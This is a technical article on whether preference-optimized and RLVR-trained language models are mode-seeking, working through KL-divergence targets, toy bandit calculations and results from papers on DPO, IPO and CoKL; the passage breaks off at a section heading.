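# Empirical tests for mode-seeking behavior in preference-optimized language models

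## What mode-seeking means and what a test has to separate

A language model first learns to predict text, then usually learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization comes next and adjusts the model toward answers that people prefer. The adjusted model tends to give better but less varied answers. Something similar happens in a closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program marks each answer right or wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe models that become more accurate on a single try but often do worse when they get many tries at the same problem.

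Researchers often attribute this to "mode-seeking" training. A mode is a group of outputs that count as the same answer, or as the same way of solving a problem. A method is mode-seeking if the trained model gives some modes less probability than the method's target distribution does, and gives others more. It is mass-covering if the model keeps probability wherever the target has it, even if that means putting some on poor outputs. Both definitions depend on the target, and leaving it out causes much confusion.

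Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has been described as both mode-seeking and mass-covering. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) calls it mode-seeking because it uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the model near its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same label for the same reason. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that DPO minimizes the forward divergence to the best possible policy, which would make it mass-covering, and *Cal-DPO* (2024) also ties DPO's preference loss to the forward direction. All four works describe the same loss, but they disagree because some measure distance from the starting model and others from the best possible policy.

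### The target that the objective defines

Take a single prompt. A language model gives every possible answer y some probability, and the reinforcement learning literature calls this distribution a policy, π. The model as it stood before preference optimization is the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that turns the comparisons into a score r(y), and an algorithm then looks for the policy that maximizes

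J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from π. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from the reference policy. RLVR often uses the same objective, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log ratio between two distributions:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/p(y)].

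The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. For a trained policy π and target p, the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the policy's samples, and the forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over the target's samples.

The policy that maximizes J has a known form, the tilted optimum:

p\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

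where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β[log p\*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. Substitute that for the reward in J and the reference terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β[log Z − KL(π‖p\*)].

Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof of this identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Because Z does not depend on π, raising the objective is the same as lowering the reverse KL to p\*. This remains true if the search covers only a restricted set of policies.

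DPO starts from the same formula. The rearranged expression for r(y) contains log Z, but Z cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and fit the policy to the pairs directly, by minimizing

−log σ(β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Given enough pairs of the right kind, and a model able to represent it, the minimum is again p\*.

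Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each its own mode. A and B are correct and earn reward 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is about 7.39 for A and B and 1 for C. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 2.956, 0.739 and 0.500, and dividing these by their sum, Z = 4.195, gives the tilted optimum in the second row below. The third row shows a policy that has narrowed.

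| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio A:B | Chance of a correct answer | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4:1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.705 | 0.176 | 0.119 | 4:1 | 0.881 | 0.717 |
| Narrowed | 0.871 | 0.010 | 0.119 | 87:1 | 0.881 | 0.639 |

A is four times as likely as B in both the reference policy and the optimum. The formula multiplies the probabilities of answers with equal rewards by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same for any β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) states this as a general result. The optimum looks less varied in one sense, since its most common answer has a share of 0.705, compared with 0.50 in the reference. This is entirely because probability has shifted away from wrong answers.

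The narrowed policy is as accurate as the optimum, so a test that scores single answers cannot distinguish them. But the narrowed policy gives B a probability of 0.010, while the tilted optimum gives it 0.176, so the policy is mode-seeking relative to that optimum. It also scores worse on J, so a perfect optimizer with the same reward, β and reference policy would not settle on it.

### Distance from the reference and distance from the optimum

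The objective J thus involves two divergences. One is the penalty KL(π‖π_ref), written into the formula. The other is KL(π‖p\*), which the identity brings out. When Omura and colleagues call DPO mode-seeking they are describing the penalty. When Ji and colleagues tie DPO to the forward KL they are describing the path from the policy to p\*, and their argument concerns DPO's loss, since for RLHF they derive the same reverse KL as in the identity above. Both statements can hold at once. (There is a further route to the first label: Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, class DPO as mode-seeking because its loss pushes down the probability of rejected answers.)

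Reversing the penalty does not necessarily make training mass-covering, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents a similar idea for DPO, using other divergences to trade concentration on a few high-reward answers against coverage of all plausible ones. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that in reinforcement learning, changing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) moves the optimum to a different family of distributions, β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. For answers A, B and C, this gives about 0.647, 0.162 and 0.191. The wrong answer keeps more probability than before, and A is still four times as likely as B.

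They also prove that gradient ascent on this objective is not, in general, the same as minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target. The later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the broader claim that the regularizer helps determine both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. Swapping the penalty therefore changes both, so anyone who then sees more diverse output cannot attribute it to mass-covering behavior without checking the new target.

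*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two divergences in GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm, which scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. One is GRPO's penalty toward the reference policy, and the other is the reverse KL toward a target built from the reward. The paper attributes the collapse onto one kind of answer to the second. That is the right divergence to examine, but whether minimizing it must lose modes depends on what the model can represent.

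### When the direction changes the final result

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (the kind behind most image generators), gives the usual explanation of the two labels, which is based on what happens when a policy drops an answer. In the forward KL, the term for an answer that the target includes grows without limit as the policy's probability for it goes to zero. In the reverse KL, an answer with zero probability under the policy contributes exactly zero. *TMPO* concludes that a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty" under the reverse KL.

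That last step goes too far, because reverse KL does penalize losing a mode. If all of B's share in the tilted optimum moves to A, B's term vanishes but A's term rises, so the reverse KL to the optimum goes from 0 to 0.197 and the objective J falls by about 0.098. This penalty is finite, whereas the forward KL for the same change is infinite. Still, a policy that can match the target exactly gains nothing by dropping a mode.

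A finite penalty matters when the policy must incur some penalty whatever it does. GX-Chen and colleagues show this by first fitting a single Gaussian, a bell curve with only an adjustable center and width, to a target it cannot match. The result is the textbook behavior: minimizing the reverse KL concentrates the curve and avoids regions where the target is low, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it over everything the target covers. They then replace the Gaussian with a categorical distribution, which has a separately adjustable probability for each of many bins and can therefore take any shape. By the end of training, both directions closely match the target. The usual labels for the two directions therefore describe how a fit compromises when it cannot match the target.

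Testers can't assume that minimizing the reverse KL will make a model drop a mode, even when the model family is too small to represent the target. Omura and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of two by minimizing the reverse KL, and the result spread over both components and the valley between them. They treat this as a failure of mode-seeking and propose a modified DPO to correct it.

*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to argue for the forward direction. If the KL divergence between the policy and the target is below δ, no answer's probability differs between them by more than √(δ/2). But the inequality holds with the two distributions in either order, so a policy whose reverse KL to the target is close to zero has not lost any sizable mode either.

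GX-Chen and colleagues consider large pretrained models flexible, more like the categorical distribution than the Gaussian. Ji and colleagues, like Dymetman, emphasize a proof that models which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time cannot match some distributions of the tilted form. The proof does not establish how much probability a large model misplaces on an ordinary mathematics problem. Whether the direction of the KL matters in practice depends on that amount, which has to be measured.

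### Four causes of narrow output

A model can give few kinds of answer because its target is narrow. When two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's preference between them, so a reference that favors A over B by 400 to 1 produces an optimum that does the same. Unequal rewards can also narrow the target, especially when β is small. Suppose the reference favors A by only 4 to 1, and the grader gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.9. The optimum then favors A by about 4.9 to 1 at β = 0.5, about 30 to 1 at β = 0.05, and roughly 88,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common training settings produce such narrow targets. A policy that has collapsed onto A has then reached its target, so it is not mode-seeking by the definition above. An optimizer that matched the target more closely would not bring B back, though a different reward or a larger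 β could.

Some RLVR recipes drop the penalty, which leaves the objective without a unique optimum. With β = 0, a policy that always answers A scores 1, as does a policy that always answers B or any mixture of the two. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the tilted optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. In the example, the filtered model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.20. It is a sensible comparison for runs without a penalty, although the objective in those runs scores it no higher than a policy that always answers A.

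The reverse KL divergence becomes a cause of concentration, at the expense of coverage, when the model cannot represent the target. Dymetman constructed an example that can be calculated exactly. The outputs are strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model, which also uses the first token. At β = 0.1, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, one of nine correct strings. Other policies in the same restricted family are much closer to the filtered model, but they produce more wrong strings, and the KL penalty is so weak at this β that the reward term outweighs it.

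Optimization can also narrow the output on the way to a broad target. Tajwar and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL for categorical distributions, where both should end at the target. After one step of gradient descent on the forward KL, the change in each answer's log probability is proportional to p\*(y) − π(y). Under the reverse KL, it is proportional to π(y)[log(p\*(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖p\*)]. Both expressions omit a constant shared by all answers. The factor π(y) in the reverse KL makes the log probabilities of already likely answers change faster. Starting from the reference policy in the example, with a learning rate of 1, a single reverse-KL step raises the ratio of A to B from 4:1 to about 5.4:1, while a forward-KL step raises it to about 5.0:1. Both ratios should return to 4:1 if training continues long enough, but developers often stop early to prevent overfitting, so the finished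 model can keep some of this narrowing.

The path of optimization can also cause collapse. Dymetman repeated the three-token experiment with a policy able to represent the filtered model, computed the gradients exactly, and still saw collapse when β was small. Removing wrong strings produced a steep early gain, which pushed the policy toward a single correct string before it could get near the target. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β removed much of the collapse. Since the target and the model family were unchanged, the difference came from the optimization path.

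The last cause is incomplete data coverage. Tajwar and colleagues point out that the various preference methods share one optimal policy in theory, but reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation. Consider DPO with a dataset that compares A with C many times and never includes B. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and C have changed relative to the reference. A policy with 0.847 on A, 0.010 on B and 0.143 on C therefore has exactly the same loss as the tilted optimum. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that a DPO policy can satisfy the paper's condition on how well it has learned the reward and still be arbitrarily far from the reference policy in forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). That divergence becomes large when the trained policy gives almost no probability to answers that the reference gives.

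Reinforcement learning generates its own data, so coverage depends on what the policy samples. In a group of eight answers sampled from the reference policy, B is missing about 43% of the time, and in those groups no example of B earns a reward. If human raters favor A over B, however, the preference pairs do cover B, and the raters' preference enters the reward. The target is then narrow again, even though the preference came from a dataset.

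The narrowed policy in the table gives only limited evidence about why it narrowed. Someone who knows the reward, β and the reference policy can rule out a narrow target, because the optimum gives B a share of 0.176. But the policy's three probabilities don't show which of the remaining causes is responsible. To find out, an experimenter has to retrain with one change: a more flexible model, a longer run or a different starting point, or comparisons that include B.

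## Small problems where every probability can be computed

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers can't directly compare its probabilities with those of the tilted optimum. They get around this with bandits, problems in which a policy makes one choice and receives a reward. The experimenter writes the reward formula and can calculate the probability of any choice. If there are only a few choices, a computer can calculate the entire tilted optimum and track how the policy's probability shifts between choices during training.

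### A reward with a single peak

The usual starting point is the bandit problem from Tajwar and colleagues (2024). The policy receives one token from a vocabulary of 100 and generates a response of ten tokens from the same vocabulary. A known formula scores each token, and the reward is the average of the ten scores, so no reward model can introduce errors. The policy is a transformer with only 0.9 million parameters.

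The reference policy gives the most probability to tokens near number 15, and the probability falls slowly on either side. One reward peaks at token 20, close to the reference's own peak. The other peaks at token 70, which is about an eighth as likely as token 20 under the reference. If the reference picks each token independently, a string of ten 70s is about a billion times less likely than a string of ten 20s.

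Tajwar and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from the reference policy and trained on that fixed data in several ways. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of the ten and makes it more likely. Reward-weighted regression makes all ten more likely, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, learns from pairs by minimizing

(log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β))².

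IPO learned a better policy than best-of-N or reward-weighted regression. Its lead over the better of those two was smaller when the reward peaked near the reference model's most likely tokens. With that reward and one-token responses, a simpler version of the problem, best-of-N beat IPO. On the reward that peaks at token 70, where a perfect response earns 1, IPO reached 0.82 with fixed data and 0.92 when it trained on new samples from the current policy. Reward-weighted regression, a purely supervised loss, reached 0.88 with new samples, which was better than IPO with fixed data.

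These results show how fast and how far each method moves a policy toward a single peak. Each reward has only one peak, so no policy in this bandit could keep one good region and lose another. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the KL divergence's direction, because the methods have different targets. With unlimited data and perfect training, a best-of-10 response would beat about 91% of the reference's responses on average, and a response from IPO with the β used here, 0.05, would beat about 95%. Some of IPO's advantage over best-of-N would therefore remain even with perfect optimization. Reward-weighted regression has a still narrower target, since its usual setting multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000 for each standard deviation of reward. It still did worse than IPO, probably because training on a weighted likelihood can only reproduce responses that are already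 in the data.

### The negative gradient

Tajwar and colleagues explain IPO's advantage by what they call a negative gradient, a term in the update that pushes down the probability of particular responses. Best-of-N and reward-weighted regression have no such term. DPO does, because for each pair its gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

c [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)],

where c is a positive number that shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair. Reinforcement learning has one whenever it subtracts the average reward, since below-average samples then get negative weights.

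To test the idea, the experimenters added a term to best-of-N that lowers the probability of the nine responses it would otherwise discard. This closed the performance gap with IPO. The comparison has fewer confounds than one between whole methods, but the added term still changes the target. The new loss can fall without limit as the rejected responses approach zero probability, so they had to stop applying the term to a response once it became rare enough.

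The argument that lowering a rejected answer's probability makes a method mode-seeking depends on the claim that the freed probability goes mostly to answers the policy already favors. This is easy to check for a policy with independent logits, where each answer has its own adjustable score z(y) and a probability proportional to exp(z(y)). A gradient step that only lowers the log probability of a rejected answer raises every other score in proportion to that answer's current probability. In the earlier example, A has probability 0.40, B has 0.10, and C, the wrong answer, has 0.50. One step against C with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.40 to A's score and 0.10 to B's. This raises the ratio of A to B from 4:1 to about 5.4:1, even though the step didn't use any comparison between A and B.

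DPO's update, by contrast, raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, while the contributions to all other answers' scores cancel. If a dataset contains "A beats C" and "B beats C" equally often, the scores of A and B rise equally and their probabilities stay at 4:1 throughout training. A can still pull ahead if it appears in more pairs, which is likely when the pairs come from the reference policy, but in that case the data causes the gap, not the update.

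Tajwar and colleagues' proof for contrastive losses such as DPO also shows less than the term "mode-seeking" suggests. It shows that, for suitable pairs, training with a negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers at least as much as training without one. "Mode-seeking" here means that the policy moves quickly toward preferred answers. The proof doesn't compare preferred answers with each other, so it doesn't establish that the policy gives any of them less probability than the target does.

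### Four answers, ten steps

Their one-step formulas for the two KL directions, given earlier, are better suited to that question. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) derives the same gradients. A forward step changes an answer's score by the difference between its target probability and its current probability. A reverse step scales every change by the answer's current probability, so a rare answer's score changes slowly even when its probability is far below the target.

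In an example with four answers, the policy starts with 0.20 on A, 0.05 on B, 0.40 on C and 0.35 on D, and the target gives A and B 0.45 each and C and D 0.05 each. (A reward could produce this target by scoring B enough above A to offset B's lower starting probability.) With a learning rate of 1, the first forward step adds 0.25 to A's score and 0.40 to B's. The initial KL(π‖p\*) is 1.241, and the log ratio of target to current probability is 0.811 for A and 2.197 for B, so the first reverse step adds 0.20 × (0.811 + 1.241) = 0.41 to A's score and 0.05 × (2.197 + 1.241) = 0.17 to B's. Repeating the two updates gives the following results.

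| Steps | Forward KL: A | Forward KL: B | Ratio A:B | Reverse KL: A | Reverse KL: B | Ratio A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 4.0 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.085 | 3.4 | 0.328 | 0.065 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.401 | 0.181 | 2.2 | 0.571 | 0.086 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.418 | 0.403 | 1.04 | 0.506 | 0.309 | 1.6 |
| Target | 0.450 | 0.450 | 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 1.0 |

After three steps the reverse-KL policy has the higher total probability of a good answer, 0.66 against 0.58. It also puts more probability on A than the target does, while B has less than a fifth of its target probability. An experimenter who stopped there would see the behavior that "mode-seeking" describes. By step ten most of the imbalance has gone, and with more steps both policies reach the target. This kind of test can detect differences in speed and temporary concentration, but it can't show that a method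 converges to a narrower distribution.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that the reverse KL separates two equally likely answers with different targets faster than the forward KL does, but their proof requires the answers' current probability to exceed a value between the two targets. If both answers now have probability 0.05 and the targets are 0.45 and 0.35, the forward step opens a gap of 0.10 between their scores, while the reverse step opens a gap of only 0.013. The theorem therefore does not easily explain the bandit results, where IPO's advantage was greatest when the best responses were rare under the reference policy. The small transformer may have avoided this problem because it could improve one token at a time, and single tokens were much less rare than whole responses.

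Training can temporarily concentrate nearly all probability on a response that is not the best one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes exact policy-gradient training on one prompt. Response 1 has a reward of 1, response 2 has a reward of 1 − 3ε for small ε, and all others have a reward of 0. The starting model gives response 2 twice the probability of response 1. Early on, both are far better than average, and response 2 gains faster because it is more common. Response 1's small advantage in reward only begins to matter once the zero-reward responses are nearly gone. By then, response 1's probability has fallen to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)), even though the average reward rose the whole time. For ε = 0.0001, this is about 10⁻¹¹. The best response eventually recovers with exact gradients, but a training run that learns from samples would practically never sample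 it again.

The direction of the KL divergence can also matter less than what the target contains. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which the forward KL loses a mode and the reverse KL keeps it. The model is a mixture of two bell curves, one for an old skill, with weight w, and one for a new skill. If the curves don't overlap and the training data show only the new skill, the forward KL equals log[1/(1 − w)] plus a term that doesn't depend on w. It is lowest at w = 0, so minimizing it removes the old skill, even though the forward KL is supposed to be mass-covering. The reverse KL has a different target, a mixture that gives the old skill weight α, and it is lowest at w = α.

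The comparison isn't like-for-like because the two divergences use different targets, and a policy that covers its target covers only what that target includes. The paper's formulas show that the forward KL to the same mixture is also lowest at w = α, and that mixing a fraction λ of old examples into the training data moves the forward KL's minimum from w = 0 to w = λ.

### When every comparison goes the same way

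IPO was motivated by a concern about DPO that is unrelated to the direction of a KL divergence. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when raters always prefer y. The logistic function σ reaches 1 only at infinity, so the difference in reward must be infinite, and the tilted optimum gives y′ a probability of zero whatever β is.

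With two answers and unanimous data, DPO's loss is −log σ(βh), where h is how much the log probability ratio of the preferred answer y to the other answer y′ has grown relative to the reference policy. The loss keeps falling as h grows, so it has no minimum at any finite h. A larger β changes how quickly the loss flattens out but doesn't create a minimum. IPO's squared loss does have a minimum, at h = 1/(2β). If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, IPO ends with 62% on the preferred answer at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

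This can happen even when raters disagree. Suppose they prefer y 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is then log 4, and at β = 1 the true optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of y over y′ by 4, which leaves y′ with 20% if the two answers started out equally likely. But if the dataset compares the pair three times, y has a 51% chance of winning all three, and if it compares them only once, y has an 80% chance of winning. Whenever y wins every comparison, minimizing DPO's loss drives the probability of y′ to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn that this kind of overfitting could be a substantial problem for language models because the space of possible answers is so large.

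Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF with a separate reward model might overfit less. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, so it never learns infinite rewards, and the policy trained on it stays closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. They support the argument with small bandit experiments in which IPO did better than DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, summarizes the outcome as showing that DPO is prone to overfitting and IPO avoids it.

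A DPO policy that gives only one answer in this bandit is not necessarily mode-seeking. If the preferences really are unanimous, the target contains only that answer, and the policy matches it. If the preferences are 80–20 but the sample happens to be unanimous, the policy gives y′ less probability than the true target does because there is too little data. The distinction between the true preferences and the sample matters most when there are two good answers. If A and B both always beat C and raters split evenly between A and B, DPO removes C and keeps the balance between A and B. If the dataset contains only one comparison of A with B, and A happened to win, the loss is lowest when the policy gives B no probability.

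### Twelve correct answers and a small network

One experiment comes closer to testing for lost modes, because each problem has several correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty called CoKL, for correctness-conditioned KL. An ordinary KL penalty compares the whole policy with the whole reference policy, while CoKL penalizes only changes in how probability is divided among correct answers. The penalty is KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), where π_ref⁺ and π⁺ are the reference policy and the trained policy, each conditioned on being correct. This is a forward KL toward the filtered model. The aim is for RLVR to make the policy as accurate as it can without changing which correct answers it favors.

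The test has 48 clusters of problems and 200 possible answers, 12 of them correct for any given cluster. Each correct answer counts as a mode. The experimenters first trained a small network, which served as the reference policy, to put about 10% of its probability on the correct answers. They used skewed distributions in which the most common correct answer is between about 12 and 390 times as likely as the rarest, before some random variation.

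They then trained copies of it for 1,000 steps to raise the probability of a correct answer. One copy had no penalty, and each of the others had an entropy bonus, a forward KL, a reverse KL, a Jensen–Shannon penalty (a symmetric relative of the KL) or CoKL. Because there are only 200 answers, they could calculate the expected reward and the penalties exactly instead of estimating them from samples. They tried penalty strengths from 0.0005 to 0.3 and averaged the results over five random seeds.

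The experimenters measured the total probability of a correct answer, the divergence KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), and coverage@64, usually defined as the share of correct answers that appear at least once in 64 samples. An answer with probability p appears with a chance of 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, so coverage@64 depends strongly on accuracy. Twelve equally likely correct answers have an expected coverage of 41% when their total probability is 0.10 and 99.5% when it is 0.96, although the split among them is the same. To control for this, the experimenters chose the penalty strength for each method that ended closest to 96% correct. At that matched accuracy, CoKL kept higher coverage than the alternatives throughout training and a much lower divergence among correct answers.

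The divergence result is weak evidence on its own, because the experimenters score CoKL on the same quantity it trains on. Coverage@64 is more independent, but it isn't very sensitive to moderate losses. If an answer's probability halves from 0.08 to 0.04, its chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples only falls from 99.5% to 93%. At a probability of 0.01, the chance is 47%. The measure therefore mainly detects answers that have become rare, which is useful if the worry is that a model can no longer produce them.

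The same paper's most informative result is a theorem comparing the optima. CoKL's optimum keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct answers, as do the optima under a full forward or reverse KL. The three differ only in the total probability they give correct answers, which is 1 for CoKL and less than 1 for the other two at any positive β. If the reference policy gives correct answers a total probability of 10%, the formulas give an optimum of 96% at β ≈ 0.19 for the reverse KL and β ≈ 0.045 for the forward KL. Both values are within the range tested in the experiments.

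A full-KL policy that had reached its optimum at 96% accuracy would divide probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, so it would have lost none of them. The coverage gap between these policies and CoKL must therefore have come from unfinished training or from a network that could not represent the optimum. The update formulas make unfinished training plausible. With independent logits, the reward raises common correct answers fastest, and a reverse-KL penalty restores the others slowly because its effect on an answer's logit is proportional to that answer's current probability. CoKL changes a correct answer's logit in proportion to π_ref⁺(y) − π⁺(y), so it still strongly raises an answer whose probability has fallen close to zero. Training for much longer, or giving each problem its own set of logits, would show whether unfinished training explains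 the whole gap.

The same reasoning doesn't extend to every method in the comparison. The target for the entropy bonus gives all twelve correct answers equal probability, so even a perfectly trained model would divide probability among them differently from the reference policy. The copy trained without a penalty has no single target. A low score therefore means something different for each method, although the plots present them all the same way.

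### What carries over to language models

Each answer in the four-answer example has its own score, whereas a language model's answers all depend on the same parameters. With independent logits, a DPO step on one pair always raises the probability of the preferred answer. Tajwar and colleagues found that this can fail even in their bandit, where a small transformer handles many prompts. With few prompts, IPO made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. As the number of prompts grew, both could become less likely, and the probability went to responses outside the data. They saw the same difference in larger models trained with DPO. The probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, while the probability of preferred answers rose in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on a different dataset, where the two answers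 in each pair differed more from each other. A calculation with independent logits can't predict whether preferred answers will become more or less likely in a language model.

The broader pattern from the bandit did carry over to language models. DPO beat supervised training on preferred answers when Tajwar and colleagues rewarded unusually short responses, and the two performed similarly when the best length was already typical of the data. However, these experiments again measured reward and did not count modes.

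Exact calculations also leave out sampling error. The four-answer example and the CoKL bandit update every answer at every step, including those that a real training run would never sample. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan point out that even when the optimum of a reverse-KL objective keeps an old mode, training can lose that mode if small batches contain no examples of it. The CoKL experiments on Qwen3 language models had to estimate the penalty from groups of eight sampled answers. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 16% of groups contained no correct answer, so half of the penalty's gradient was missing in those groups. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 3% of groups contained no correct answer.

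In those language-model runs, the experimenters also trained models on mathematics and then on chat, and measured how much mathematical accuracy remained. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 69.8% before chat training. Afterwards it was 62.2% with CoKL, 62.3% with a full forward KL, 56.0% with no penalty and 23.6% with a full reverse KL. CoKL clearly outperformed the forward KL in the bandit, but the two were nearly equal here. The reverse-KL result is hard to interpret because the experimenters had chosen its strength on a smaller model, and that strength was 0.001, compared with 1 for the forward KL. None of these figures measures coverage, because a model can stay accurate while losing all but one way of solving each problem.

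Modes are the hardest part of these problems to transfer to language models. In a bandit, the experimenter decides in advance that there are twelve correct answers and that each one is a mode. A language model can write the same solution in an enormous number of ways, and how it spreads a mode's probability over different wordings can affect training. Suppose two modes each have a probability of 0.20 and a target of 0.40. The first is a single string, and the second consists of 100 equally likely strings. With independent logits and a learning rate of 1, one reverse-KL step raises the ratio of the first mode's probability to the second's from 1 to about 1.24, and one forward-KL step raises it to about 1.22. The first mode becomes more likely than the second under both divergences only because its probability is concentrated in one string. Shared parameters probably soften this effect in a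 real model, since training on one wording also makes similar wordings more likely.

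## Calculating whether the optimum itself has many modes

Comparing the probabilities of two answers under the tilted optimum takes very little information, even for a language model, because the constant Z cancels from their ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues use this ratio to ask whether a perfectly trained policy, with good data and unlimited computation, would be diverse. They informally call a solution multimodal if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability.

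### The ratio between two answers

For answers y₁ and y₂, the formula for the tilted optimum gives

log [p\*(y₁)/p\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

The first term on the right compares the two answers' probabilities under the reference policy, and the second is the reward gap divided by β. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, only the second term remains and the ratio is exp(gap/β). GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. The higher-reward answer is then about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

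With a KL penalty, the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference policy could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse, which follows if "collapse" means a probability of exactly zero. But when one answer is favored over another by 10⁴³ to 1, no feasible number of samples would include the less likely one.

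The second term vanishes when rewards are equal, which is why answers A and B kept their reference ratio earlier. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 options. Although the policy started out uniform, with no preference for the common answers, it never ended up favoring the rarer of two equally rewarded regions.

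If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two answers equally likely:

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, y₁ has a reward of 0.75 and y₂ has a reward of 1.0, with log probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference policy. The optimum makes them equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and the simulated policy did switch from favoring y₁ to favoring y₂ between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.5, the optimum makes y₁ about 4 times as likely as y₂, and at β = 0.01 it makes y₂ about ten billion times as likely as y₁. Their probabilities are within a factor of two only if β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. With three or more good answers, usually no single β makes them all equally likely, because each pair is equally likely at a different β.

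*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a related result about strategies, which it defines as groups of outputs that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that strategy, under either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Under the KL penalty, a strategy with 10% of the reference policy's probability gets at least 99% of the optimum's once its lead exceeds about 6.8β, which is 0.0068 at β = 0.001.

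How far this applies to RLVR depends on what the policy can control. Correct answers all earn 1, but some strategies succeed more often than others. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference policy and succeed 95% and 90% of the time, with β = 0.01. If the policy can choose a strategy but not whether an attempt succeeds, the average rewards differ by 0.05, and the optimal policy uses the better strategy e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the other. If the policy can adjust the probability of every answer separately, it can remove the failed attempts, and the optimal policy uses the better strategy only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as often. A real model is presumably somewhere in between, since it can learn to avoid some but not all of its mistakes.

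### Majority preferences

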